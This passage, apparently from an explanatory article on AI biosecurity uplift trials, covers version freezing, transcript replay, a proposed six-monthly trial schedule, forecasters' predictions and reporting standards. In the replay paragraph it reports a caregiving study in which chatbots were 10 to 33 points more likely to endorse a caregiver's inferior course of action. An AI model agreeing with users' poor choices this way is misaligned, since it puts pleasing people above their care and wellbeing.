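That third arm is possible only if someone has kept the old model running. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to identify every version clearly. A fixed version has to cover the system's built-in instructions, safety filters and added tools, since changing any of these can alter what participants get. Providers could offer old versions through a secure research environment without making them public. Researchers who use a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy themselves.

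In a trial of a few weeks, it hardly matters if the frozen model falls behind what people use elsewhere. In a two-year trial, it would be better to let the AI arm use current models and keep a smaller group on the original one.

Researchers can update an old result more cheaply by replaying its transcripts. They take a stored conversation, stop it just before one of the old model's answers, and have a new model answer instead. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a study of chatbots' advice to caregivers, used this method to compare models. The researchers gave every model the same history because the models' own answers would have led to different conversations. When the caregiver favoured an inferior course of action, the models were 10 to 33 percentage points more likely to agree with it.

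Replaying the wet-lab transcripts could show whether new models would have given better answers, and the reanalysis described earlier found that 2026 models avoid several of the old models' mistakes. But a replay can't show what participants would have done with those answers. Suppose the old model gave correct advice on some decision 50% of the time, and 60% of people who got correct advice followed it successfully. The success rate was then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If a replay shows that a new model is correct 90% of the time, and people still follow correct advice 60% of the time, the success rate should rise to 54%. But if the new model's answers are harder to follow, and only 45% of people who get correct advice follow it successfully, the rate rises to about 41%.

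Later parts of a conversation are harder to replay fairly. The caregiving study used only points where all the earlier advice had been appropriate. The wet-lab transcripts contain many poor answers, so a new model would often have to continue from a mistake it might never have made. Replays therefore work best for opening questions and for choosing which decisions a new trial should examine closely.

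### A trial every six months

AI companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, too little time for a careful trial. Righetti therefore wants the twice-yearly trials mentioned earlier to run alongside benchmark tests of each model. Each trial would cover several models and show whether good benchmark scores still go with real uplift.

Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle to running trials than money. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost under $4 million. A single trial costs about as much as a leading biology benchmark, with one benchmark estimated at $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million. Models now beat most benchmarks within months, and a benchmark they have beaten can no longer show that a model is less capable than experts.

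The proposal is clearly better than relying on benchmarks alone, but two trials a year would still give late and imprecise results. If each took six months to publish, like the first, the newest published evidence would be between six and 12 months old. Reporting within two months would reduce that to between two and eight months.

Precision is the harder problem. The wet-lab trial's margin of error on its main outcome was about 8.4 points either way. If a second trial were equally precise, the margin on the change in uplift between the two would be √2 times as large, or about 12 points, so a comparison could easily miss a rise of eight points. Righetti notes that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward, which is true if everyone in the AI arm can use all the models. Researchers would need more participants to measure each model's effect separately.

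Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting new participants as new models come out. This could ease both problems, because researchers could publish running totals and combine data from neighbouring months. They would have to keep recruiting control participants too, since a control arm from last year would not show what people can now do without AI.

The schedule relies on companies being able to act quickly if a trial shows that safeguards are needed. Safeguards take months to develop, so Righetti wants companies to build and test them beforehand.

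### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

A trial of novices measures how many of them complete certain tasks. Governments want to know how much AI changes the chance of a catastrophe, which requires judgment about many things outside the trial. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure that judgment. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people who didn't yet know the wet-lab trial's main result to predict it: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

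| | Completion without AI | Completion with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the survey is only weak evidence that superforecasters predict trials better than specialists do.

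The forecasts were more clearly wrong for the AI arm than for the control arm. With so few completions, the control arm's result is compatible with a true completion rate from about 3% to 15%, which includes the median forecast of 12%. The AI arm's result is compatible with a rate from about 2% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

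Forecasters also said how they would react to a repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% of the AI arm succeeded and 5% of the control arm did, the median estimate would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% before. If 50% of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. These answers roughly fit a straight line:

outbreak risk = 0.2% + 0.02% × (percentage of novices who succeed)

The line gives 0.3% when 5% succeed, 0.7% when 25% do and 1.2% when 50% do. If it describes how forecasters think, about two-thirds of the risk they see at today's low success rates has nothing to do with how novices perform in the trial. It would come from things like laboratory accidents and trained specialists. (The line connects medians, so no single forecaster need think this way.)

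Such surveys record expectations in advance, so nobody can later dismiss a surprising result as obvious. They also show how much a trial would change people's minds, which helps a funder decide whether to pay for it. In this case, a fivefold difference between the arms would roughly double the median forecast of outbreak risk.

But a survey can't show whether the outbreak estimates are right. Having no such outbreak in 2028 is almost equally likely whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.7%. Predicting one trial well doesn't show that someone can predict rare disasters either. Forecasts were much closer together in the second round, but by then forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's result, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

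The forecasts for later trials may be too low. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. By the rough calculation earlier, better planning advice alone could have raised the 2025 success rate to about 10%. Parry and colleagues also note that AI's benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters' near-term predictions.

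### What a report has to disclose

Readers can make these judgments only if a report includes the necessary facts. Two recent sets of standards cover most of them. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, but it is designed for reports of chemical and biological benchmarks and gives only provisional advice on uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines for randomized trials, but nobody has yet tested them in practice. The table combines the items from both that matter most for applying a result elsewhere.

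| What to report | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| How researchers recruited people, and participants' expertise and experience with AI | Compare them with the target group |
| Results for subgroups chosen in advance | Reweight |
| Exact model versions, safeguards, tools and training | Date the result and judge the quality of help |
| What the control arm could use, and how many people broke the rules | Work out what the uplift is relative to |
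| Both arms' results, with intervals | Compare the uplift with a threshold |
| Why the researchers chose the task, and its known limitations | List the untested routes |
| Which results would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone recorded this in advance | Check that nobody moved the threshold |
| Who paid for the study and who controlled its publication | Allow for conflicts of interest |

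McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to describe any serious disagreement about what the results meant, and to state how long their staff had to consider them before release. A company that got its results the day before a launch had little chance to act on them.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed study can get full marks if its report describes the flaws. Such a report is still useful, because readers can take the flaws into account.

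#### When details are dangerous

Some details of a misuse study could help an attacker, such as the exact task or the step at which the AI was most useful. McCaslin and colleagues let companies leave these out of the public report if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party publishes a statement confirming this. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest giving approved readers fuller reports and having advisory boards decide what is safe to publish.

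Companies may want to leave more out of their reports than security justifies. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the number of participants, their education, how long they had, whether the safeguards were on or how wide the uncertainty interval was, so if a report omits these details, security is probably not the reason. A report can also describe the task without naming the procedure, for example as "a multi-day laboratory procedure with harmless materials".

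The reliability of an outside statement also depends on how much access the outsiders had. Confirming that a company handed over the missing details is much easier than checking its analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore ties the strength of a claim to how far outsiders have tested it. It cites research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. In the wet-lab trial, for example, outside researchers lowered the count of people with a workable DNA assembly plan from 56 to 29, which was possible only because they could read the laboratory notebooks.
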